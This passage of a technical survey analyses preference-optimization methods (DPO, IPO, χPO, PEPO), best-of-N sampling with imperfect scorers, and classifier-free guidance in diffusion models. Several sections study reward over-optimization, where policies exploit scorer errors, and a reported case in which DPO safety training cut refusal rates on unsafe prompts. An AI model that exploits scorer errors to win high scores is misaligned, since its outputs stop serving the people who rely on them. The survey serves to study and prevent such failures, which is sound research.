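Their explanation is a theorem about a single pair. Let c be the logarithm of how many times likelier the reference policy is to give the rejected response than the preferred one. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the pair's DPO loss is at most −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. At β = 0.1, if the reference policy is 100 times likelier to give the rejected response, the loss must fall to 0.49 before the pair is ranked correctly. For c = 20 the threshold is 0.13, and for c = 47, the standard deviation of the log-ratios in Yang and colleagues' data, it is 0.009. The average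 loss can therefore fall a long way, mostly because margins widen on pairs that were already ranked correctly, while the badly ranked pairs stay in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the DPO objective is ill-suited to producing high ranking accuracy, but the ideal RLHF policy also leaves some pairs in the wrong order. In the example with 60% agreement, its loss on a vote for y₁ is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51, just above the threshold for a flip.

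They also say that they do not advocate ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, since a model could rank recorded responses well and still write bad ones. In their training runs, Pythia's ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

### When the preferred response also becomes less likely

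Since the DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities, it can fall while both responses become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the probability of preferred responses during such training. Whether this is a fault depends on which responses gain probability. In the earlier three-response example with β = 0.1, people prefer the second response to the first, but the ideal policy still cuts the second's probability from 0.3 to about 0.0001 because the third is better than both.

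In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used a single prompt and one-word answers. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answer, then ran DPO. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. These probabilities are averages over ten choices of prompt.

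The cause is how a network represents words. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector h and scores each token z by the inner product of h and that token's vector W_z. The gradient, with respect to h, of the gap between the preferred and rejected tokens' log-probabilities is W₊ − W₋, the difference between their vectors. Training moves h in that direction, which raises the score of any token whose vector points the same way.

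When two tokens are similar, subtracting their vectors removes most of what they have in common. Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, −1). Then "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1). A step of length one in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If "Yes" was more likely than "Never" at the start, "No" becomes less likely.

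For longer responses, Razin and colleagues prove a similar result under the simplifying assumption that training can adjust every hidden vector freely. This result leads to a similarity score that can be computed before training. They split UltraFeedback into subsets by this score and trained Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each. The subsets with higher scores always produced more displacement. Edit distance between the two responses, which had been suggested earlier as a predictor, did not predict displacement.

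The most worrying result is that DPO training meant only to make a model refuse unsafe prompts can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, drew two responses to each from the model itself, and labeled refusals as preferred. After DPO training on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on test prompts were similar.

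The responses were sampled from the reference policy, as many DPO theorems require, so the source of the data does not explain the failure. Each prompt had only one pair of responses, and for more than 70% of prompts both were refusals. Comparing two refusals did nothing to keep harmful answers unlikely. With unlimited samples, each prompt would have had many comparisons between a refusal and a harmful answer, which would have determined the ratio of their probabilities.

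Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusals less than filtering did. They think displacement may usually be harmless in ordinary instruction tuning, where DPO often improves results.

### IPO: a finite target for each label

Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses the infinite target directly. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues) replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed policy μ. This probability lies between 0 and 1 and is defined even when preferences are cyclic, so IPO needs no Bradley–Terry assumption. The optimum is again a tilted distribution, with the average probability of beating μ in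 place of r.

The loss for one recorded comparison is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the change from the reference policy in the log-ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's. At β = 0.1 the loss is lowest at h = 5, so fitting a single label multiplies the probability ratio by e⁵ ≈ 148 and no more. If a share p of people prefer the first response, and h is measured for the first response over the second, the average loss is lowest at h = (p − ½)/β.

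But IPO has a different target from RLHF and DPO. In the opening example, with 60% agreement and a reference ratio of 1/100, IPO's optimum for that pair alone is h = 1, which gives a ratio of 0.027, while the RLHF optimum is a ratio of 0.58. On the log scale, IPO moves the ratio for such a pair at most a quarter as far as DPO does at the same β. Part of IPO's protection against over-fitting therefore comes from having a target closer to the reference policy.

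The IPO optimum also depends on which policy generated the responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes it as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and the sampling policy μ. In the three-response example, if nearly all sampled responses are the worst one, the win probabilities of the second and third are 0.73 and 0.88. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the reference policy's odds of the third against the second by about 4.5. If nearly all samples are the best response, the factor is about 10. This difference would remain even with unlimited data, whereas an unrestricted DPO policy under Bradley–Terry would reach the same optimum from either source.

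*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) says that IPO resolves over-optimization in DPO because IPO's preferences are bounded while DPO's implicit reward is not. This argument is sound for the IPO objective, which averages over responses from the policy in training, but the offline loss never samples from that policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the offline loss controls the ratio of two responses' probabilities but not either probability itself, so with too few comparisons the optimum is not unique and the KL regularization fails again. Razin and colleagues did observe likelihood displacement when they repeated their experiments with IPO.

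The original paper's experiments are also modest. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove performance guarantees and report better results than DPO on "some illustrative examples". According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the evidence on over-fitting comes from a synthetic bandit experiment, which involves choosing among a few fixed options and uses no language model. Benchmark comparisons with large models came later.

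### A penalty on poor coverage

Over-optimization means that the training objective keeps improving while the responses get worse. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that, with a fixed dataset, the algorithm causes much of this problem. A cautious learner should need only single-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover the good policy it is trying to match. The known guarantees for DPO require all-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover every policy the network could learn, because DPO may overrate a response that the data barely contain.

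Half the time, the reference policy in the example gives a safe response with reward ½. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. All remaining responses have reward 0. With probability about 13%, neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrong about which one is better.

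With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless rare response a probability of 96% after a wrong guess, although the reference policy produces it once in 2,000 draws. Average reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. Every response in the data also loses probability, which is likelihood displacement with a different cause. The network can represent only two reward functions, and it extrapolates the wrong one to responses that nobody compared.

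χ²-preference optimization (χPO) changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). This adds a second penalty, the χ² divergence, which is the coverage coefficient C of the trained policy up to a constant. For rewards between 0 and R, the KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about e^(R/β). The χ² penalty reduces this to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factors are 22,000 and 11.

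In the example, χPO makes the same wrong guess at the same β but assigns only 0.5% probability to the worthless rare response and 99% to the safe one. DPO can also recover if the developer raises β. At β = 0.15, it assigns 94% probability to the safe response and earns an average reward of 0.47, compared with 0.50 for χPO. The claim that no β makes DPO competitive depends on how the error shrinks as n grows, and on a more complex example in the paper's appendix.

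The theorem for χPO guarantees that, with n preference comparisons, the trained policy's reward falls short of a comparison policy's by at most a constant times √(C·log|Π|/n), where C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient and |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward. The guarantee requires Bradley–Terry preferences, comparisons between draws from the reference policy, a network that contains the ideal χ²-regularized policy, bounded implicit rewards and full optimization of the loss. It also requires the right β, which depends on the unknown C, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose this β from data. Choosing β without regard to C still gives a guarantee, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with C² instead of C.

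The bound is useful for its scaling, but it is little help in predicting the result of an actual run. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has log|Π| ≈ 10¹⁰ if one counts every setting of the weights, so the bound is uninformative until n exceeds ten billion.

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1b, a model with a billion weights, to summarize online posts. The theorem requires the compared summaries to be drawn from the reference policy, but these cannot have been, because they come from the TL;DR dataset of 2020 and Pythia dates from 2023. The win rates shown here are based on GPT-4o's judgments and averaged over three runs.

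| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the two methods produce statistically indistinguishable results. χPO degrades much less with a small β or long training, as the theory predicts. But at the same β, χPO is more strongly regularized because it adds an extra penalty with the same weight, so the lower half of the table compares a regularized method with one that has almost no regularization left.

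Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of guarantee when, as in IPO, preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can take any form, no algorithm can guarantee success from single-policy coverage alone, even when it is given two candidate preference models, one of which is correct.

### Pessimism from an ensemble

The responses in preference data often come from models other than the reference policy, which violates the condition that they be drawn from that policy. UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, show how this can cause errors, using a toy example with three options and no text. The best option made up 93% of the data,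 but the reference policy almost never chose it. χPO treated that option's high estimated reward as unreliable and picked a worse option.

The paper's method, PEPO, splits the data into L separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, after a correction for scale, and rescales the results to sum to one. Policies trained on different data tend to agree where there is plenty of evidence and disagree where there is little, so taking the minimum penalizes responses with little evidence.

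The proof depends on this minimum being pessimistic. If a response wins k of N comparisons against another, a shift in each policy's loss is designed to make the policy's estimate of that response's chance of winning equal k/(N + 2). A single estimate may be too high, but the minimum is too high only if all L estimates are, which has probability at most e^(−2L/7). To cover every pair at once with failure probability δ, the theorem sets L to 3.5·log(|X||A|²/δ), where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses.

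For one prompt and the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of the earlier example, that means about 16,000 policies. Barla and colleagues ran two to four. With three policies, the bound guarantees pessimism for a given pair only 58% of the time. The number of comparisons that the theorem requires also grows with |A|², so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for text of realistic length.

The printed proof has a gap as well. It sets the derivative of the loss to zero separately for every pair, which assumes that a policy can match all the observed win rates at once. Suppose a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, each in 7 of 10 comparisons. The proof then requires an implicit reward difference of log(7/5) ≈ 0.34 for all three pairs, but the difference between a and c must be the sum of the other two, 0.67. Finite samples almost always violate this condition, even when the true preferences satisfy it. The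 proof also leaves the estimate arbitrary for pairs missing from part of the data. A different argument might establish the theorem for three or more responses, but this one doesn't.

The method in the main language-model experiments also differs from the proved one in nearly every component.

| Component | Theorem | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A separate probability for every response | A frozen network with small trainable add-ons |
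| Shift in the loss | Computed from each pair's counts | 0.1 for every pair |
| Minimum over policies | Over whole responses | At each token |
| Output | Exact random sampling | The most probable token at each step |

For the token-by-token version, Barla and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the version's estimation error, but they do not bound that error. It could be large, since this version is even more pessimistic.

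PEPO nevertheless did well in the experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's leveled off once L was large enough. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss would not have given the best win rate. With each method at its best epoch, PEPO reached 76.1% on Llama, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised loss. On Mistral the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. All of these results come from a single random seed, and the best epoch was chosen on the same benchmark used for the reported scores.

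Barla and colleagues also tried the exact sampler, which draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree. The acceptance rate fell toward zero during training, and an evaluation that took 1.25 hours with the token-by-token version took about 80 hours with the exact sampler. For their speed comparison, they therefore used a milder rule that subtracts 0.1 standard deviations from the average of the policies' probabilities. Their guarantee for that rule requires subtracting √(L − 1) standard deviations, where L is the number of policies, or 1.41 for three policies.

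## What survives when the scorer is imperfect?

Best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N draws from the reference policy, is the simplest setting for studying scorer error. It involves no training and developers can run it exactly as written, so the main gap between theory and practice comes from the scorer.

### How far best-of-N moves from the reference policy

Early theory compared the gain in score with the KL divergence from the reference policy. For the divergence, many papers used the formula

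KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Let u be the share of the reference policy's draws that score below a given response. A single draw has density 1 at every u between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence between the two distributions is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over the winning responses, which equals log N + (N − 1)·E[log u]. For the highest of N draws, E[log u] is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

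This derivation treats u as continuous, which assumes that the same response never comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses, so the true divergence cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6 at N = 100 and keeps growing with N. In the earlier example with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, best-of-4 returns the three responses with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The true divergence is 0.52, and the formula gives 0.64.

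If no response has probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. It is therefore accurate for long, open-ended answers and moderate N, but poor for prompts with one obvious answer. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already noticeably too high at N ≈ 20. Because of this mistake, published curves of win rate against KL made best-of-N look slightly worse than it is.

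Beirami and colleagues also proved that the win rate of best-of-N against the reference policy is at most N/(N + 1). This is because each of N + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the highest, and best-of-N chooses from N of them. In their small examples, best-of-N came close to the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence.

All these results use the same score to choose the response and to judge it. In one of the experiments, the reward is the negative of the response's length, and the theorems also apply there. A 99% win rate at N = 99 would then mean only that best-of-99 is good at finding short responses.

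### Why a larger N can hurt

Huang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on best-of-N, separate the scorer from the true reward. In terms of the coverage C and the scorer's mean squared error ε², their upper bound for best-of-N, with constants and logarithms left out, is

regret ≲ R_max·C/N + √(N·ε²),

where R_max is the largest possible reward and N has to be somewhat larger than C.

The first term falls as N grows because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second arises because a response must be among the N draws to be selected, so best-of-N returns it with at most N times its probability under the reference policy. The mean squared error on the returned responses is therefore at most N·ε², and the average error is at most √(N·ε²).

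Suppose the reference policy produces one worthless response with probability 1 in 10,000, and the scorer gives it the top score of 1. The scorer rates every other response correctly, and always below 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-100 returns the worthless response 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time, and the share approaches 100% as the number of draws grows.

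The best N balances the two terms and leaves a regret proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that this rate is tight. For every N, there is a problem with small C on which best-of-N does no better, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound for all algorithms, ¼·√(C·ε²), is proportional to ε, which is smaller than ε^(2/3) when ε is small. If the mean squared error falls by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for best-of-N improves by a factor of 10, while an optimal method's would improve by a factor of about 32.

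These are worst cases, and a larger N doesn't always hurt. The outcome depends on which responses get the very highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for questions with right and wrong answers, assuming that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution. Accuracy rises and then falls if right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. The turning point is roughly

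N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct and wrong answers. With a difference in means of 1 and a difference in spread of 0.5, N* is about 7. With a difference in spread of 0.25, it is about 3,000. It would be hard to choose a safe N in advance from a quantity this sensitive, especially since it can differ for every prompt.

### InferenceTimePessimism

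Best-of-N has only one setting, and N controls both how hard the method searches and how much it trusts the scorer. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims at the policy that maximizes average score minus β times a χ² penalty, the same kind of penalty that χPO adds during training. That policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where r̂ is the score and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight grows in proportion to the score above a cutoff, whereas the tilted distribution's weight grows exponentially.

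The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average exactly 1 over these draws. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
3. Draw N more responses and go through them in turn, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible, (R_max − λ)/β.
4. Return the first accepted response, or one extra draw if none is accepted.

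In the three-response example, with scores 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the cutoff is λ = −0.5. The weights are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the algorithm accepts the responses with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The resulting policy is (0.30, 0.45, 0.25).

As in χPO, the penalty caps the weights. For β = 0.1 the cap is 11, however large N is, so the algorithm returns the worthless response with the top score at most about 0.11% of the time. More draws only make the sampling more exact.

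Once N is large enough, the theorem bounds the regret by a constant times the sum √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β. With β = √(ε²/C), all three terms are equal and the bound matches the lower bound up to a constant. Best-of-N can't match the lower bound in general, even if the developer uses C and ε to choose N. But the β that gives InferenceTimePessimism this guarantee also depends on C and ε, which are both unknown.

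Huang and colleagues call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", which slightly overstates what they prove. Their guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, but they acknowledge in a footnote that performance itself can fall if it started out better than the guarantee.

### What the experiments confirm

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and on 512 problems from the harder MATH dataset. They used several small language models as reference policies and four reward models as scorers, generated about 20,000 responses per prompt, and resampled from these to simulate different values of N. The results for Mistral-7B at N = 8,192 are typical. The figures are relative changes in accuracy from a single draw, and the scorers are listed from smallest to largest.

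| Scorer | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With the weakest scorer, best-of-N is worse than not selecting at all, and pessimism prevents the damage. Across all the models and tasks, pessimism with this scorer beats best-of-N in ten of eleven comparisons and ties in the other. With ArmoRM, best-of-N is ahead in seven of eleven. On a GSM8K prompt that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so a larger N could only help and pessimism was a disadvantage. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that softening best-of-N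 helps most when the scorer is poor.

The experiments confirm that a large N can hurt and that the χ² penalty protects against it. The comparison somewhat favors pessimism, since it uses the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N. The implementation also departs from the algorithm by using the same draws to find λ and to select a response, and by falling back on best-of-N when it accepts nothing. Huang and colleagues attribute a small dip in accuracy at low β to this fallback.

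The claim that best-of-N is suboptimal even with the right N remains untested. Huang and colleagues report that the two methods perform similarly once N is tuned, and they attribute this to the tasks. Each answer is either right or wrong, and the ideal policy spreads its probability over the right answers in the same proportions as the reference policy. The ratio π*/π_ref is then the same for every right answer, so its maximum equals its average, C. They prove that when this maximum is small, best-of-N with a suitable N achieves the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor. The tasks therefore fall in the one regime where their theory predicts little difference. They also tried AlpacaEval 2, where answers can be better or worse rather than just right or wrong, but with 128 prompts and five repetitions the results were too noisy to separate the methods.

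### The verdict reverses under win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) returns to the question a year after that paper, which Block also co-wrote. It argues that average true reward is often the wrong thing to measure, because nobody observes it. Developers usually see only which of two responses a judge prefers. The paper therefore defines regret as a shortfall in win rate against the reference policy. It defines scorer error, ε_pw, as the probability that the scorer and the true reward disagree about which of two draws from the reference policy is better. If only one of them rates the two draws as tied, that counts as half a disagreement.

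In one respect, ε_pw fits best-of-N better than mean squared error does. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error, but it doesn't change ε_pw or which response best-of-N returns.

They also replace C with a finer measure of coverage, E_M, the amount of the good policy's probability that lies above M times the reference policy's. For a policy that always gives the third response in the running example, which has reference probability 0.1, E_5 is 0.5 and E_10 is zero. Up to logarithms, the bound for best-of-N is

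win-rate regret ≲ N·ε_pw + E_N.

They prove a matching lower bound: for any algorithm there is a problem on which the regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of M·ε_pw + E_M over all M. Best-of-N with the right N is therefore optimal up to a logarithm. (The lower bound assumes that no single response has positive probability. That is never literally true of a language model, but it is a fair approximation for long text.)

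A large N can still hurt, since the first term grows with N. Sriraman and Block propose a simpler remedy than InferenceTimePessimism. Their method draws N responses and returns one at random from the top 1/M by score. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks from the 100 highest-scoring responses. No response can become much more than M times as likely as under the reference policy, so extra draws don't increase the risk, and the bound becomes M·ε_pw + E_M + 1/N.

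They also prove that the χ² policy behind InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than this rule. For any factor c, there is a problem on which the policy's win-rate regret, even with the best β, is at least c times the rule's. This can happen because the χ² policy weights responses by the size of their scores, while win rate depends only on their order.

### How both theorems can be true

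The two papers measure success differently. They also make different assumptions about the scorer, and neither assumption implies the other. A construction that Sriraman and Block use in an appendix shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the scorer gives the top 10% of responses the same high score. Almost all of these have a true reward of 1,000, but one in a hundred is worthless, like the remaining 90%. The scores don't distinguish the good responses from the worthless ones in this group, so an algorithm that picks among the group with equal probability returns a worthless one 1% of the time.

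That lowers average reward by 10 points, or by 10,000 if the 1,000 is raised to a million. It lowers win rate by half a percentage point, whatever the size of the reward, because a response can't do worse than lose a comparison. The pairwise error is only about 0.001, but the mean squared error is huge if the scorer's values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem of Huang and colleagues gives no guarantee here.

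In the opposite case, a scorer makes small random errors on responses that are nearly equal in quality. It can get a quarter of those close comparisons wrong even when its mean squared error is arbitrarily small. These mistakes hardly affect average reward, but they matter for win rate, which counts a narrow loss as a full loss.

In the first paper, the bad cases for best-of-N involve rare responses that carry a lot of the total reward but have little effect on win rate. Win rate seems a sensible measure for a chatbot's style, but it is the wrong one if the rare response is a dangerous instruction, because it gives that response no more weight than a slightly clumsy sentence.

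When rewards are simply right or wrong, the theories no longer disagree. Win rate against the reference policy is then ½ + ½(a − a_ref), where a is the policy's accuracy and a_ref is the reference policy's, so win rate and accuracy rise together. Results on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH therefore can't show which theory is right. Sriraman and Block report no experiments of their own. They describe earlier experiments as mostly favoring tuned best-of-N, which is a stronger claim than Huang and colleagues' report of "similar" results.

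Their setting is closer to practice than the earlier one, but benchmarks can use a different opponent. AlpacaEval compares a model with a fixed opponent, often a stronger model, rather than with the model's own reference policy. Sriraman and Block extend the theorem to this case by multiplying the error term by L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for a response to the reference policy's. If the opponent gives each token of some 200-token response a probability 10% higher than the reference policy does, L is at least 190 million, which makes the bound useless.

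The bound is loose even without L. If a scorer misorders 5% of pairs, N·ε_pw reaches 1 at N = 20, and from there the bound gives no information because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. Pairwise error also doesn't measure where the mistakes occur. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy on comparisons can be insufficient to predict over-optimization. As in the normal-distribution example, mistakes among the highest-scoring responses matter far more than mistakes in the middle.

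### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Both papers assume that rewards have a known upper limit. Without one, even a strong KL penalty may fail to control scorer error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the scorer's error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−st). They prove in their first theorem that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

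The construction takes the rare responses that score above t and raises their total probability to c/t. Suppose the chance of a score above t is t^(−3), which gives an average score of 1.5. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% lifts the average score to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 0.001% gives the same average with a divergence of 0.0003. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, each change would produce a divergence of about 10.

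When V is light-tailed and the divergence is near zero, the average of V stays close to its average under the reference policy, so almost all of the gain in score is error. The tilted distribution does not exist in this case, because Z is infinite and the objective has no maximum. The theorem shows that bad policies with excellent scores exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that score and divergence would both grow, which might still improve V.

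Their positive result is that if X and V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the average of V under the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The printed proof is circular because it assumes that the limit is infinite. Independence allows a short replacement proof. The weight exp((V + X)/β) factors into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so tilting acts on V as if the error weren't there. But this requires tails lighter than any exponential. With ordinary exponential tails, which also count as light, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.

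Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real scorers meet the theorem's condition, which papers of this kind rarely do. They used two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on the random sequences, which were ambiguous.

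Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama's log-probability of producing it was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.4. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, whereas the gains in the theorem require little divergence.

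This is decent evidence that these two models were not catastrophically exploitable in this way, but not that their errors were harmless. The experiment measured the score U rather than the error X, covered two small models from 2023, and searched a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Strictly, no scorer with a finite number of possible inputs can be heavy-tailed, so the practical question is whether its scores look heavy-tailed over the range an optimizer can reach.

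The independence assumption is the weaker point. Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors probably violate it. They use this to explain why earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found over-optimization with reward models that may well have been light-tailed. In their example, V is standard normal and the scorer is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive noise. As the required score rises, the average V among the responses that meet it tends to 1 (the paper gives 0). With no error, it would grow without limit.

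The top-1/M rule of Sriraman and Block also selects responses by requiring a high score, and best-of-N with a large N does nearly the same. Best-of-N can't reach the extreme policies in the heavy-tail theorem, because its likelihood ratio is at most N. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives an upper bound of order (log N)^(1/θ) on the average score of best-of-N, where θ is 1 for exponential tails and smaller for heavier ones. But limiting the score doesn't guarantee quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average V of responses scoring above a threshold returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises, so very strict selection would be no better than taking the first draw.

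## Does guidance in image models sample from the distribution it names?

Guided image generation does not sample from the distribution given in its usual derivation, even with perfect networks, because the error is in the sampler. Several papers have proved this since 2024, and two from 2026 give exact formulas for what the sampler produces instead. Best-of-N sampling, by contrast, runs as its theorems describe, so its errors come from the scorer. It is less clear that the mismatch in guidance does any harm, since some of the best image scores come from methods that no longer target the distribution in the derivation.

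### Diffusion sampling and guidance

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise. During training, a network sees real images with random noise added and learns to predict the clean versions. Its predictions also give the score, ∇log p_t(x), the direction in which the log-probability of a noisy image x rises fastest at noise level t. A sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps, using the score at each one, until the noise level reaches zero. The two standard samplers are DDIM, which is deterministic, and DDPM, which adds a little fresh noise at every step. With exact scores and infinitely small steps, both reproduce the distribution of the training images.

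To ask for a particular kind of image, developers give the network a condition c, such as a class label or a text prompt. Plain conditional sampling tends to produce incoherent images that don't follow the prompt well, for reasons that Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, call unclear. Guidance strengthens the effect of c. Classifier guidance, which dates from 2021, adds the gradient of a classifier that can read noisy images:

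∇log p_t(x) + γ·∇log p_t(c|x).

Classifier-free guidance followed a year later and needs no separate classifier. By Bayes' rule, ∇log p_t(c|x) equals ∇log p_t(x|c) − ∇log p_t(x), so the guided score becomes

γ·∇log p_t(x|c) + (1 − γ)·∇log p_t(x).

One network can supply both scores if developers hide the label in some of the training examples. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling, and a larger γ pushes the sample further from what the network would draw without the label.

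At zero noise, this is exactly the score of

p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ),

which is the same, up to a constant, as p(x)·p(c|x)^γ. It is the tilted distribution again, with log p(c|x) as the reward and β = 1/γ. From there it is a short step to the claim that guided samplers draw from this distribution, and much of the literature took that step.

### Tilting and adding noise do not commute

The sampler uses the guided score at every noise level. To reach the target, it would need the score of the distribution produced by tilting first and then adding the right amount of noise. Guidance instead adds noise to the conditional and unconditional distributions separately, then tilts the results. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) point out in *What does guidance do?* that tilting and adding noise do not commute.

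The error is easy to compute in an example from Bradley and Nakkiran, where an "image" is a single number, the unconditional distribution is N(0, 2), with mean 0 and variance 2, and the conditional distribution is N(0, 1). For γ = 3, the target has variance 0.5. Adding noise of variance 1 raises this to 1.5, and the sampler should use the score of that noisy target. Guidance instead tilts the noisy distributions N(0, 3) and N(0, 2), which gives an inverse variance of 3/2 − 2/3 = 5/6, or a variance of 1.2. The guided score therefore pulls samples toward zero too strongly, in this example at every noise level above zero.

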